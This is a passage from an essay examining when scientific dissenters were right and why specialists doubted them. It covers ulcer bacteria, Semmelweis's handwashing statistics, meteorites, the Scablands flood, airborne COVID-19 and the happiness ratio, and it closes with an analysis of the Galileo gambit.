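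Where the bacteria survived, 61% of ulcers healed, compared with 92% where they were gone. These figures may exaggerate the difference, because doctors checked two weeks after treatment ended, when some ulcers healed by cimetidine could already have returned. The relapse figures are stronger evidence. Among patients whose ulcers had healed, 84% of those still infected relapsed (37 of 44), compared with 21% of those free of the bacteria (5 of 24).

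However, the researchers could randomise only the drugs, not who lost the infection, and bismuth might also have protected the stomach in some way other than by clearing the infection. The full results, which Warren reprints, give some evidence against this. Among patients whose ulcers healed on bismuth without the antibiotic, seven of the eight who were still infected relapsed, compared with one of the six who were not. All 14 had taken the same drug, so bismuth alone cannot easily explain the difference. But these numbers are small, and doctors had good reason to want more trials.

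Other groups supplied them. One, led by David Graham, ran a randomised trial on patients with stomach as well as duodenal ulcers and published it in 1992. In February 1994 the US National Institutes of Health asked 14 experts with no known stake in the dispute to judge the evidence. The panel heard 22 speakers, some of them sceptical, and concluded that ulcer patients who carry the bacteria need antimicrobial drugs. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine on 3 October 2005 for a discovery that the Nobel Assembly called "remarkable and unexpected", as Pincock reported in *H. pylori researchers win Nobel*.

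The acid theory was incomplete, but much of the evidence for it is still valid. Doctors now usually treat ulcers caused by bacteria with both antibiotics and an acid-reducing drug. Anti-inflammatory painkillers can also cause ulcers, and most people infected with the bacteria never get an ulcer.

### Did the establishment persecute them?

In *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy*, published by Science-Based Medicine, the physician Kimball Atwood rejects the popular story that the medical elite thought they already knew the cause of ulcers and did not want to hear another. He argues that nobody could have made the discovery much earlier, because it depended on flexible endoscopes, which became widely available only in the late 1970s, and on methods for culturing bacteria that are hard to grow. He also points out that doctors accepted microbes as the cause of Lyme disease, Legionnaires'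 disease, toxic shock syndrome and AIDS in the same few decades, which suggests that the profession was open to new infectious causes.

The dates mostly support him. No large controlled trial had shown before December 1988 that ulcers stayed away once the bacteria were gone, and a trial with a year of follow-up could not have finished much sooner. Thagard, who admires the discovery, calls the evidence in the mid-1980s "meager" and says that even gastroenterologists who were keen on the idea disliked conference talks that claimed more than the data supported. (The surgeon and writer Sherwin Nuland thought that Ignaz Semmelweis, the early champion of handwashing, hurt his own cause by antagonising colleagues.) The doubters also had a sensible argument. Thomas Lamont, a gastroenterologist who was sceptical at first, told the Lasker Foundation that some surveys had found the bacteria in more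 than 80% of people, most of whom had no ulcer.

Senior gastroenterologists also helped Marshall. Tom Waters, the head of his department, had first sent him to Warren. Another, Chris Sanderson, told him in 1981 to stop messing about and "do a proper study", according to *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, an article in the *Medical Journal of Australia*. Both men co-authored the 1988 trial, which Australia's national medical research council and two drug companies helped fund.

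The theory still met resistance. A blinded study of 100 patients deserved at least a conference poster, since conferences exist partly to share early findings. Marshall could not get money for a trial of antibiotics before he infected himself. He met widespread disbelief when he moved to the United States in 1986, and Thagard says government funders there and in Canada were slow to see the importance of the work. Companies had little reason to pay for trials of cheap antibiotics that any manufacturer could sell, although Thagard found no sign that the makers of acid-reducing drugs fought the theory.

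The delay is hardest to defend after 1994. Two years after the panel's statement, many doctors were still prescribing antacids alone, and some patients read about the new treatment in newspapers and had to tell their doctors about it. Researchers had largely agreed by then, and the delay continued mostly because the news was slow to reach doctors who seldom read clinical trials.

### John Lykoudis, who was right too early

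A Greek general practitioner, John Lykoudis, decided in 1958 that an infection caused gastritis and ulcers. He made a pill called Elgaco from three antimicrobial drugs and vitamin A, and eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost perfect results. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966, and the Greek authorities repeatedly refused to approve the pill. In 1968 a disciplinary committee of the Athens Medical Association fined him 4,000 drachmas, and prosecutors indicted him.

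Atwood thinks Lykoudis was treated unfairly but had a weak case. Lykoudis never saw the bacteria, grew them or showed them to anyone else. When officials asked which organism he meant, he suggested one known germ after another. His notes on thousands of patients do not record how each one fared.

Lykoudis relied on patients who said they were cured, some of whom had X-rays to support this. But in the 1978 cimetidine trial, 38% of patients on placebo healed within six weeks. If all of Lykoudis's patients had had ulcers and had healed at that rate, more than 11,000 would have recovered even if his pill did nothing. His two biographers believe that Elgaco worked, partly because doctors now know that antibiotics can cure ulcers. That is uncertain, since success depends heavily on which drugs are used. In the 1988 trial, tinidazole with cimetidine failed to clear the infection in 95% of patients.

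In 1967 Lykoudis proposed a fair test to the Minister of Health. Professors at a state hospital would give Elgaco to 50 ulcer patients and conventional treatment to another 50, and if Elgaco failed, he would become a laughing stock. The government refused. David Gorski, a surgeon who writes for Science-Based Medicine, says that such a trial was possible at the time, with X-rays in place of endoscopy, but that Lykoudis had too little evidence to make the idea look plausible. Officials could not distinguish him from the many sellers of useless remedies, some of whom also ask for trials.

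The Greek authorities were right not to approve Lykoudis's pill, but they should have agreed to test it, because ulcers were common and a trial of 100 patients would have been a small effort for an answer. Lykoudis could have improved his chances by recording what happened to every patient and asking a microbiologist to look for the bacterium. He died in 1980, a year after Warren first saw it.

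## Why did handwashing fail to persuade most doctors?

In May 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor in his twenties, told staff at a Vienna maternity clinic to wash their hands in a chlorine solution before examining women in labour. Over the next 21 months, about one patient in fifty died of childbed fever, an infection that follows childbirth, compared with about one in nine in earlier years. Many doctors agreed that washing helped, and his successor kept it going, contrary to the popular story that his colleagues sneered at the result, went back to their old habits and drove him into an asylum. Doctors objected mainly to his explanation.

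Semmelweis was not an outsider either. He had qualified in medicine and midwifery, and he worked as the assistant in the Vienna General Hospital's first maternity clinic, a post similar to chief resident today.

### Two clinics in one hospital

Until about 1840 doctors and midwives trained in both of the hospital's maternity clinics, and the death rates were similar (7.5% and 7.8% in 1836). The hospital then sent all the medical students to the first clinic and all the student midwives to the second. Semmelweis later published these death rates:

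| Year | First clinic (medical students) | Second clinic (midwives) |
|---|---|---|
| 1841 | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| 1842 | 15.8% | 7.6% |
| 1843 | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| 1844 | 8.2% | 2.3% |
| 1845 | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| 1846 | 11.4% | 2.8% |
| 1847 (washing from mid-May) | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 1848 | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The New York Review of Books reports that in the six years before handwashing began, 1,989 of 20,042 women died in the first clinic and 691 of 17,791 died in the second. It gives the second clinic's death rate as 3.3%, but those numbers work out to 3.9%, compared with 9.9% in the first.

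The day of the week decided which clinic admitted a woman, so the comparison was close to a modern trial, but it had flaws. Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, point out that women dreaded the first clinic, and healthy ones could more easily time their arrival to avoid it. Its patients were therefore probably sicker to begin with. The first clinic's reported deaths were also too low, because when deaths rose, it moved sick women to other wards, which recorded their deaths instead. In May 1841 it reported only two deaths among 255 women, but Semmelweis estimated that it had moved 60 to 80 of the women elsewhere.

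### Ruling out the other explanations

Many doctors blamed childbed fever on harmful influences in the air. Semmelweis replied that both clinics had the same air. This did not settle the matter, because textbooks allowed that bad air might do harm only under certain local conditions (Scholl 2012, *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case*). Semmelweis therefore also compared the same month in different years. The first clinic's January death rate, for example, was 20.8% in 1842 and 3.2% in 1847, so the season could not be the cause.

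Overcrowding was another suspected cause, but the second clinic was more crowded than the first because so many women tried to get into it. Semmelweis also ranked 76 months at the first clinic by the number of births. In the busiest month, January 1846, 13.4% of the women died, but the death rate was higher in 24 of the quieter months.

Semmelweis tested some smaller differences between the clinics by removing them. A priest used to ring a bell as he walked through the first clinic on his way to the dying, and some people thought this frightened women into illness. The priest stopped at Semmelweis's request, but the death rate stayed the same. Changing the position in which women gave birth, to match the second clinic, made no difference either. According to *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times*, a commission in 1846 had blamed foreigners, bad ventilation and dirty linen. An 1849 article,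 translated for *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020), reports that the authorities had even made the two clinics swap wards, and the deaths followed the first clinic to its new rooms. This is strong evidence that the building was not to blame.

In March 1847 Jakob Kolletschka, a professor of forensic medicine and a friend of Semmelweis, died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. His body showed the same damage Semmelweis had seen in dead mothers and newborns. Semmelweis concluded that particles from the corpse had killed Kolletschka, and that doctors and students were carrying the same particles on their hands from the autopsy room to the labour ward. Student midwives did not attend autopsies. His idea also explained why women with very long labours, whom students examined many times, nearly always fell ill in the first clinic but not in the second.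 Semmelweis himself had dissected corpses almost every morning before examining patients, and he later wrote that only God knew how many women had died early because of him.

### The figures before and after

In April 1847, 57 of 312 women died in the first clinic. Handwashing began in mid-May, and 36 of 294 women died that month. Deaths fell to 6 of 268 in June and 3 of 250 in July.

The death rate rose above 4% again that autumn. In October the doctors started their rounds with a woman who had an infected cancer of the womb, and 11 of the next 12 women they examined developed childbed fever. Until then Semmelweis had required staff to wash with chlorine only when they entered the ward. He now required it before every examination, and concluded that decaying matter from living patients could also cause the disease. In 1848, 45 of 3,556 women died, and two months passed without a death.

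Stang and colleagues recalculated the death rates over longer periods and found 11.3% from July 1840 to October 1846 and 2.0% from June 1847 to February 1849. But the rate was already down to 4.9% from November 1846 to March 1847, before anyone washed with chlorine. Semmelweis explained that another assistant, Franz Breit, had replaced him for those months, and that Breit and his students seldom attended autopsies. Deaths rose sharply when Semmelweis returned. This fits his theory well, but a sceptic could reply that deaths had once halved without any washing.

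Hidden transfers cannot explain the improvement. Semmelweis said that in June 1847 the clinic stopped moving women with childbed fever to other wards. Stang and colleagues calculate that the clinic would have had to hide another 360 deaths in 1848 for its true death rate to match that of 1846.

### Could it have been chance?

The first printed report was a December 1847 editorial by Semmelweis's supporter Ferdinand von Hebra. Historians disagree about which figures it gave. Kadar and Croft say it compared a death rate of 18% before handwashing with 2.45% afterwards, which treated two terrible months as typical. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, say it covered the last seven months of 1847, when autumn outbreaks raised the average to 3.04%.

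At that point it was reasonable to suspect that the improvement was due to chance. From May to September 1843, without chlorine handwashing, the first clinic recorded 32 deaths among 1,047 women, or 3.1%. From June to November 1847, with chlorine handwashing, it recorded 48 among 1,568, which is also 3.1%. Professor Levy of Copenhagen and Johann Klein, who ran the first clinic, both thought the improvement might be a statistical fluctuation. Levy also doubted that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails could kill anyone, which was sensible before doctors knew that living germs multiply inside the body.

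In April 1849 Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg who had watched the washing begin, published yearly figures up to the end of 1848. The *Gazette médicale de Paris* replied in 1850 that epidemics of childbed fever rise and fall unpredictably, so deaths could have dropped after the washing began without dropping because of it. Kadar and Croft think this was the main objection in Europe. The logic is good, but Wieger's figures had already made the objection much weaker. 1848 was the clinic's best year since 1822, just before teaching with corpses began. The gap between the two clinics had also closed, which is hard to explain by an epidemic fading by chance.

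Semmelweis tried to answer the sceptics with animal experiments. He put infected matter into the wombs of nine rabbits that had just given birth, and seven of them showed damage like that in the women who had died. Friedrich Scanzoni, a German professor of obstetrics, objected that such crude treatment would obviously poison an animal. Scholl considers this criticism fair because Semmelweis used large doses and apparently no untreated rabbits for comparison.

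### One cause for every case

In a May 1850 lecture, Semmelweis claimed that every case of childbed fever came from absorbing decaying animal matter. Most doctors then defined a disease by its symptoms or by the damage they found in the body. Carter (1985), in *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the Rise of Germ Theory*, points out that a disease defined this way can have many causes, just as a cough can. On the usual definition, Semmelweis's claim was false. He made it true by including the cause in the definition, and one critic complained that this was only a trick with words. When nobody seemed to have infected a patient, Semmelweis could say that matter had decayed inside her own body, which made his theory very hard to test.

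The first announcements suggested that Semmelweis blamed only corpses for childbed fever. That explanation also did not fit the midwives' clinic, where 7.6% of patients died in 1842 even though the student midwives did no autopsies.

Carl Braun, who replaced Semmelweis in 1849, listed thirty possible causes of childbed fever, including emotional upset, chills and the pressure of milk. Infection from corpses was number 28. But Braun said he kept up the chlorine washing, and he wanted to ban students from examining women on days when they had touched a corpse. *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant* (Jadraque and Carter, 2017) compares the deaths under Braun with those under Semmelweis. From April 1849 to the end of 1853, the clinic had 66 more deaths than it would have had at Semmelweis's average rate. If the rate had gone back to its 1846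 level, there would have been about 2,208 more.

The first clinic's death rate jumped to 9.1% in 1854. Semmelweis suspected that his successors had let handwashing lapse, and he may have been right. But the midwives' clinic also had its worst year since 1842, so carelessness among the doctors probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

Braun also suggested that microscopic germs in the air might cause epidemics of the fever, an idea that Semmelweis dismissed. In the 1860s Braun encouraged his assistant, Carl Mayrhofer, to look for them. Mayrhofer found microbes in discharges from more than a hundred victims and killed rabbits by injecting them with the microbes. Braun was therefore closer than Semmelweis to identifying what doctors' hands carried, although Semmelweis was right that their hands were dangerous.

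Before Semmelweis, Alexander Gordon in Aberdeen in 1795 and Oliver Wendell Holmes in Boston in 1843 suspected that doctors and midwives carried the disease from one patient to another. Semmelweis thought his view differed from that of English doctors because they accepted decaying matter as one cause among several, while he considered it the only cause.

### Silence, insults and politics

Semmelweis published nothing himself until the late 1850s. He and his students wrote to obstetricians abroad in 1847, but he left the early reports to friends. In his book, dated 1861, he explained that he had expected the truth to win in time without his help. Because of the delay, other doctors had to judge his theory from a partial account, although they could read the main figures in Wieger's article.

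After his book got harsh reviews, Semmelweis wrote open letters to his critics. He called Scanzoni a murderer and "a medical Nero". The letters may have lost him support, but they cannot have been the reason doctors rejected his theory more than ten years earlier.

Politics played a part in Vienna. Klein belonged to the hospital's conservative old guard, while Hebra and two other rising doctors, Josef Skoda and Carl von Rokitansky, took Semmelweis's side. Jadraque and Carter argue that these allies used his success against Klein without fully agreeing with him. Carter finds no evidence that Skoda or Rokitansky ever accepted his claim of a single cause. The revolutions of 1848 in the Habsburg empire included an uprising in Hungary, which gave Klein another reason to distrust Semmelweis, his Hungarian assistant.

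Skoda persuaded the medical faculty to set up a commission to examine the results. Klein protested, possibly because he was not on it, and the ministry blocked the commission. His protest is harder to excuse than his doubts, because an inquiry could have tested whether the fall in deaths was due to chance. In March 1849 he refused to extend Semmelweis's post, although Breit and Braun got extensions. Klein also had a personal reason to resist, because if Semmelweis was right, Klein's teaching methods had killed many of his patients.

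Semmelweis left Vienna in October 1850 and became professor of midwifery at Pest in 1855, so his profession did not cast him out. His mental health broke down much later. He died in a Viennese asylum in August 1865, aged 47, after staff beat him.

### What philosophers make of the case

Carl Hempel's 1966 textbook made Semmelweis famous among philosophers by using the case as a "simple illustration" of how scientists test ideas. In Hempel's account, scientists predict what should happen if an idea is true and drop the idea if the prediction fails. The priest's bell is a neat example. But Hempel's account does not explain why so many experts were unconvinced.

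Gillies (2005), in *Hempelian and Kuhnian approaches in the philosophy of medicine*, uses Thomas Kuhn's idea of a paradigm to explain why most doctors were not persuaded. Semmelweis's theory did not fit the way doctors of his time classified diseases. Lynøe and colleagues similarly say that scientists normally put a result down to chance when it conflicts with what they already accept.

In *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, Tulodziecki (2013) argues that Semmelweis did not reason as well as philosophers had assumed, so it is no great puzzle that doctors rejected him. She says that he had twice announced a single cause before his final theory, but Kadar and Croft reply that he never published those earlier versions.

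Scholl separates the claim that washing prevented deaths from the claim that decaying matter caused the disease. The figures were good evidence for the first but weaker evidence for the second. The death rates would have looked the same if, for example, chlorine on doctors' hands had cured the patients. Semmelweis deserves Hempel's praise for how he tested washing. Tulodziecki's criticism better fits Semmelweis's claim that the disease had a single cause, because he had far too little evidence to cover every case.

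### Acting before knowing why

Doctors could have used Semmelweis's method without accepting his theory. At the old rate of 11.3%, about 400 of the women admitted to the first clinic in 1848 would have died, instead of 45. A doctor who thought there was only a one in ten chance that washing explained the difference should still have expected it to save about 35 lives a year in that clinic. Chlorine was cheap and did little harm, so washing was well worth trying. A dangerous or expensive treatment would have needed stronger evidence.

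Unlike geologists waiting for a mechanism for continental drift, obstetricians could not wait for germ theory without patients dying. Medicine also did not yet use randomised trials like those that later tested antibiotics for ulcers. Lynøe and colleagues believe that doctors would have accepted the results if Semmelweis had presented washing simply as a procedure that worked. Braun's example supports this view, since he rejected Semmelweis's theory but kept using chlorine.

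Levy wrote that his staff in Copenhagen tried not to examine women on the same day as an autopsy, but very rarely used chlorine (quoted in Sinclair, *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine*, 1909). He had good reasons to doubt Semmelweis's theory, but he could have tried chlorine washing and counted the deaths.

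## Do less familiar victories follow the same pattern?

Continental drift, ulcer bacteria and handwashing are famous partly because they make good stories, so they may not be typical. Four less familiar cases give a rough check: meteorites, a giant flood in Washington State, the airborne spread of COVID-19, and a formula for happiness. Only one of the successful dissenters was close to being an untrained amateur, and he had expert co-authors.

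### Stones from the sky

In April 1794 Ernst Chladni, a German who earned his living from lectures and concerts, published a 63-page book arguing that lumps of stone and iron fall to Earth from space and form fireballs on the way down. Most scholars thought rocks could not fall from the sky. Aristotle and Newton had also taught that there are no small bodies beyond the Moon.

Chladni had doctorates in law and philosophy and had made his name with experiments on sound. He never held a university post, but in 1794, as *The Scientific Context* points out, recognition by other scientists often counted for more than formal training or an official position. Chladni was an expert from another field, and he got the idea from a leading physicist, Georg Christoph Lichtenberg. *Ernst Florens Friedrich Chladni (1756–1827) and the origins of modern meteorite research* (Marvin, 2007) describes how he then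 spent three weeks in the library at Göttingen collecting old reports. Accounts from different countries and centuries were so alike that, as a trained lawyer, he believed the witnesses.

Scholars had good reason to distrust this kind of testimony. People had also reported rains of blood, milk and wool, and many supposed "thunderstones" had turned out to be fossils or prehistoric axes. Chladni had never seen a fall or examined a fallen stone, and Smithsonian Magazine notes that he did not visit the site of a fall to question witnesses. One German reviewer complained that he assumed whatever materials and forces his hypothesis needed.

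Two months after the book came out, hundreds of stones fell near Siena in front of many witnesses. The fall did not help Chladni at first because, according to *Siena, 1794*, no German newspaper mentioned it until 1796. More stones fell in Yorkshire in 1795 and near Benares in India in 1798.

These falls gave chemists stones to analyse. In 1802 the English chemist Edward Howard and the mineralogist Jacques-Louis de Bournon reported on four stones from different places. De Bournon used a magnifying glass to separate each stone into its components, so that Howard could test the metal grains on their own. The grains contained nickel, and so did large lumps of iron found in Siberia and Argentina. Howard believed that earlier chemists had missed the nickel because they had tested whole samples. The stones closely resembled each other but did not resemble any known rock. De Bournon argued that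 chance could not explain why the same unusual kind of stone kept turning up where people said they had seen one fall.

The chemistry persuaded several leading scientists. Most of the remaining doubters changed their minds after 26 April 1803, when nearly 3,000 stones fell around L'Aigle in Normandy. A French minister sent the young physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate. Biot mapped the stones within an ellipse about 10 kilometres long and 4 wide, and found that no local mine or ironworks produced anything like them. Cambridge University Press' *Jean Baptiste Biot founder of the scientific study of meteorites* (2021) attributes the warm reception of his report to his use of educated witnesses, since readers distrusted peasants.

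Scientists therefore took nine years to accept that stones fall from the sky, but far longer to agree on where they come from. Chladni decided in 1805 that volcanoes on the Moon had thrown them out, but had returned to his original view by 1819. Astronomers settled the matter only in the 1950s, when they showed that meteorites had been orbiting the Sun. Marvin thinks the falls and the chemistry would have established the subject by 1802 even if Chladni had never written his book.

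### The flood that cut the Scablands

In 1923, J Harlen Bretz, a geologist at the University of Chicago, proposed that an enormous flood had carved the Channeled Scablands, a maze of dry canyons and bare black rock in eastern Washington State. Bretz was an insider with a doctorate in glacial geology. Baker (2008), in *The Spokane Flood debates*, notes that Bretz had recently gained tenure and joined the editorial board of the journal that published his proposal. But a sudden catastrophe on this scale went against uniformitarianism, the principle by which geologists preferred to explain landscapes through slow processes that are still at work.

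Bretz also could not say where the water had come from. A colleague calculated that about 160 cubic kilometres a day had passed through the gap where the channels met. Bretz suggested that a volcano had erupted under the ice sheet to the north. On 12 January 1927 he defended the flood at a meeting in Washington, DC, where government geologists had prepared their criticisms. James Gilluly calculated that neither a volcano nor a warmer climate could have released so much water. W. C. Alden, who had never visited the Scablands, doubted that all the channels had formed at once. Some geologists of the time called the meeting "a lynching", according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Legacy*.

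In 1910 Joseph Pardee had already described a possible source, Lake Missoula, an ice-age lake in western Montana that formed behind a dam of glacial ice. It held about 2,000 cubic kilometres of water, enough to supply the flood for roughly twelve days at the rate Bretz's colleague had calculated. Pardee suggested the lake to Bretz in 1925, and by 1928 Bretz had accepted it as the source.

In 1940, Pardee presented the best evidence that the lake had emptied suddenly. He told a meeting in Seattle that gravel ripples up to 15 metres high and 150 metres apart covered part of the old lake floor. Pardee may have suspected a flood much earlier. In a 1922 memorandum, Alden, his superior at the US Geological Survey, had warned against publishing Pardee's results from the Scablands too soon. Bretz believed that Alden had talked Pardee out of the idea. Pardee submitted his full paper only after he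 retired, when Alden no longer had to review it.

In 1952 Bretz returned to the Scablands with two colleagues, one of whom had the job of doubting every interpretation. Surveys for an irrigation project had produced detailed new maps, which showed giant ripples on many of the gravel hills. Richard Foster Flint, Bretz's most serious critic, had called one of these hills an ordinary river terrace. Geologists generally accepted the flood by the 1960s, about forty years after Bretz proposed it, and in 1979 he received the Geological Society of America's highest medal. He originally pictured a single flood, but scientists now think that the ice dam broke and re-formed dozens of times over about 2,000 years, as The Spokesman-Review reports.

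### A virus in the air

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced on social media that COVID-19 "is NOT airborne". It held that people mainly caught the virus from droplets that soon fall to the ground, or from surfaces, so it mainly advised people to keep their distance and wash their hands. Many scientists who study aerosols (particles small enough to float in air) disagreed. In July 2020 the physicist Lidia Morawska and the physician Donald Milton published an appeal, *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of COVID-19*, with the support of 239 scientists.

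Morawska was an outsider to infection control but an expert on airborne particles, and Milton had studied how people with flu breathe out the virus. The question fell within both fields, and the aerosol scientists disagreed with official guidance more than with their own colleagues.

Infection-control specialists reasonably objected that early in the pandemic each patient infected only two or three other people on average, compared with a dozen or more for measles, the classic airborne disease. But an airborne disease can be less contagious than measles. Tuberculosis also spreads through the air, and people usually catch it only after long exposure.

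Many health authorities also assumed that only particles smaller than 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) stay in the air. Linsey Marr, an engineer at Virginia Tech, and her colleagues traced this figure to a confusion with the approximate size limit for particles that reach the deepest parts of the lungs, where tuberculosis takes hold. Much larger particles can float across a room.

No single experiment decided the dispute. After a choir rehearsal in Skagit Valley, Washington, on 10 March 2020, health officials identified 53 confirmed or probable cases among the 61 people who had attended, an outbreak that is hard to explain by droplets and shared surfaces alone. Later that year, researchers in Florida collected live virus from the air of a hospital room, up to 4.8 metres from the patients. The WHO acknowledged in July 2020 that airborne spread was possible in crowded, badly ventilated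 rooms. It gave aerosols more prominence in its public advice in April 2021 and added the word "airborne" to that advice in December.

### The happiness ratio

Nick Brown is the closest of the four to an amateur. In 2011 he was about fifty, had worked in computing, and was studying part-time for a master's degree in applied positive psychology in London. Science News' *Ratio for a good life exposed as ‘nonsense’* reports that he had no earlier training in psychology and little mathematics beyond school. Narratively's *Nick Brown Smelled Bull* describes him staring in class at a slide that claimed people flourish when they have more than 2.9013 positive emotions for every negative one.

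The number came from a 2005 paper by Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada in *American Psychologist*. Other scholars had cited the paper 322 times by April 2013. Brown doubted the number and contacted Alan Sokal, a physicist famous for getting a fake paper into a cultural studies journal. They worked through the derivation with the psychologist Harris Friedman.

Losada had borrowed equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of how a heated fluid moves. With the usual constants, the motion becomes chaotic when one quantity in the model reaches 24.7368. Losada treated this quantity as a measure of how well the members of a business team connected with each other. He and a co-author then converted it into a ratio of emotions by subtracting 1 and 16 and dividing by 8/3:

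(24.7368 − 1 − 16) ÷ (8/3) = 2.9013

Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013), in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, found no reason to think the equations describe emotions. Even if they did, the happiness ratio would depend on arbitrary choices. The 16 was only a starting value in a computer simulation. The 24.7368 depends on a constant that another researcher had set to 10 in 1962 for convenience, and raising that constant to 16 would change the ratio to 4.17.

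Fredrickson and Losada withdrew the mathematical model within months. Fredrickson still thought there might be a tipping point, and cited studies that she believed supported a relationship more complicated than a straight line. Brown, Sokal and Friedman replied in *The Persistence of Wishful Thinking* (2014). Using the averages published in 2005, they estimated that about 36% of the students classed as not flourishing had ratios above 2.9013, when hardly any should have if that value were a real tipping point.

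Brown had an easier task than Bretz or Chladni, because he only had to show that a calculation was baseless, and any mathematician could check his argument. Andrés Navas had already criticized Losada's earlier work on similar grounds in a French mathematics magazine in 2011. In a blog post about the affair, Gelman (2014) credits Brown's team with taking the trouble to publish in a leading journal, and objects to a newspaper headline that described Brown as taking on "America's academic establishment". Leinster (2014) points out in *Hilarious Takedown of Bonkers Maths in Top Psychology Journal* that Fredrickson was one of the editors of *American Psychologist*, but the journal still published the critique.

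### Does science silence the right people?

Matt Kaplan, a science correspondent at *The Economist*, argues in his 2026 book *I Told You So!* that they often do. In his summary, *The Greatest “I Told You So” Moments in History*, he blames ego and hierarchy, among other things, for the suppression of bold ideas. His main example is Semmelweis. Another is Katalin Karikó, whose work on mRNA, the molecule that carries a cell's instructions for making proteins, later led to COVID-19 vaccines. According to *New Humanist*, she was refused funding and demoted before she joined BioNTech in 2013.

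The history of meteorites gives Kaplan some support, because scholars who complained that there was no good evidence had helped to keep some of it out of print. Domenico Tata, a physics professor in Naples, examined a stone that five shepherds saw fall in 1755, but friends warned him that scholars would ridicule him if he published. The Berlin chemist Martin Klaproth analysed a stone from Siena but kept the results to himself until 1803 because the subject was controversial.

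New Humanist praises Kaplan's book but adds that outsiders are not always right and that consensus is not bad in itself. Kaplan's main example is weaker than it looks, since doctors objected mostly to Semmelweis's theory rather than to handwashing. A book about scientists who were right is open to survivorship bias, so it cannot show how often the scientific establishment silences people who are right.

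None of these four dissenters was silenced, although specialists disbelieved three of them for years. Bretz, for example, published 15 papers between 1922 and 1931. The dissenters mostly lacked evidence or a method that someone else could supply, often from a nearby field. Chemists supplied it for Chladni, and Pardee and the irrigation surveyors did so for Bretz. The aerosol scientists used physics from their own field, and Brown found a physicist to help.

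| Claim | Distance from the field | Main objection | Deciding evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chladni, 1794: stones fall from space | Expert in acoustics | Unreliable witnesses; no small bodies beyond the Moon | Nickel in the stones; the fall at L'Aigle | 9 years for the falls, over 150 for their origin |
| Bretz, 1923: a flood cut the Scablands | Trained insider | No source for the water | Lake Missoula; giant gravel ripples | About 40 years |
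| Aerosol scientists, 2020: COVID-19 is airborne | Mostly experts from nearby fields | Much less contagious than measles | Outbreaks indoors; live virus in the air | 1 to 2 years |
| Brown, 2013: the happiness ratio is baseless | Part-time student with two expert co-authors | Other data might still show a tipping point | A check of the mathematics | Months |

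## What is wrong with the Galileo gambit?

Specialists disbelieved Wegener and Bretz for decades, but both men were right about their main claims. Other people whom specialists disbelieve often compare themselves to such figures, usually Galileo. The Galileo gambit is the argument that a claim is right, or more likely to be right, because the establishment rejects or persecutes its author.

Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, used the Galileo gambit in a presidential debate in September 2011. He said the science of man-made climate change was not settled and added that "Galileo got outvoted for a spell". In *The Argument Form "Appeal to Galileo"*, Finocchiaro (2015) finds the same comparison among creationists and astrologers. He also finds a *Time* column that invoked Galileo against climate change denial, claiming it would have him rolling over in his grave.

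### Three versions of the argument

ScienceUpFirst's *Misinformer tactic the Galileo gambit* sets the argument out in steps, roughly like this:

1. The authorities persecuted Galileo, and he was right.
2. The authorities are persecuting me.
3. Therefore I am right.

The Galileo gambit has the same form as arguing that because Steve is tall and wears blue socks, and I am tall, I must wear blue socks. This form is invalid because the premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Adding the premise that authorities only turn against people who are right would make the gambit valid, but that premise is false. For example, the British Association refused a paper on pi by James Smith, who wrongly claimed that pi equals three and one eighth.

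In its strong form, the gambit claims that an idea is right because it has been rejected. Finocchiaro thinks that hardly anyone believes this. He builds on the work of Marianne Doury, who studied about thirty French television debates on astrology and similar subjects from 1988 to 1993. She found that people who invoke Galileo are drawing an analogy with his trial, and usually claim to share more with him than unpopularity. They say, for example, that their opponents refuse to look at the evidence or have religious or financial motives. The right response is to check whether those similarities are real. If rejection is the only one left, the comparison gives no reason to think the speaker is right.

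The weak form of the gambit is only the claim that rejection raises a theory's chance of being right. Browne and Kavanagh, in *You're probably not Galileo*, define the gambit roughly this way, as treating mockery or an opposing consensus as a reason to take a theory seriously even without meaningful evidence. This can work only if specialists reject a larger share of right claims than of wrong ones, which would make the likelihood ratio greater than one.

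Suppose that 1,000 people challenge a consensus and ten of them are right. Specialists reject 980 of the 990 wrong claims and eight of the ten right ones. Eight of the 988 rejected claims are therefore right, so rejection lowers a claim's chance of being right from 1% to about 0.8%. Although these specialists are poor at recognising good ideas, their rejection is still slight evidence against a claim. It would be evidence in a claim's favour only if they rejected a larger share of right claims than of wrong ones, which would be worse than choosing at random.

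Even if every truly revolutionary idea were bound to meet rejection, rejection would be little evidence that an idea is right, because wrong revolutionary ideas meet it too. If the specialists in the example rejected all ten right claims, the chance that a rejected claim was right would rise only to 1.01%.

The modest form of the gambit is the claim that rejection does not prove error. This is true, and a fair reply to anyone who treats a consensus as infallible. But it applies equally to every rejected claim, including claims that contradict each other, so it cannot favour any one of them. Some of the people Doury studied also used it to ask their opponents to suspend judgment until the question was settled. That does not follow, because a claim with a 1% chance of being right should be disbelieved for now, even though it might turn out to be true.

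### Bozo the Clown and other replies

The best-known reply comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Today in Science History's *Bozo Quotes* traces it to his book *Broca's Brain*, where he says that people laughed at Columbus, Robert Fulton and the Wright brothers, "But they also laughed at Bozo the clown." He does not mention Galileo there.

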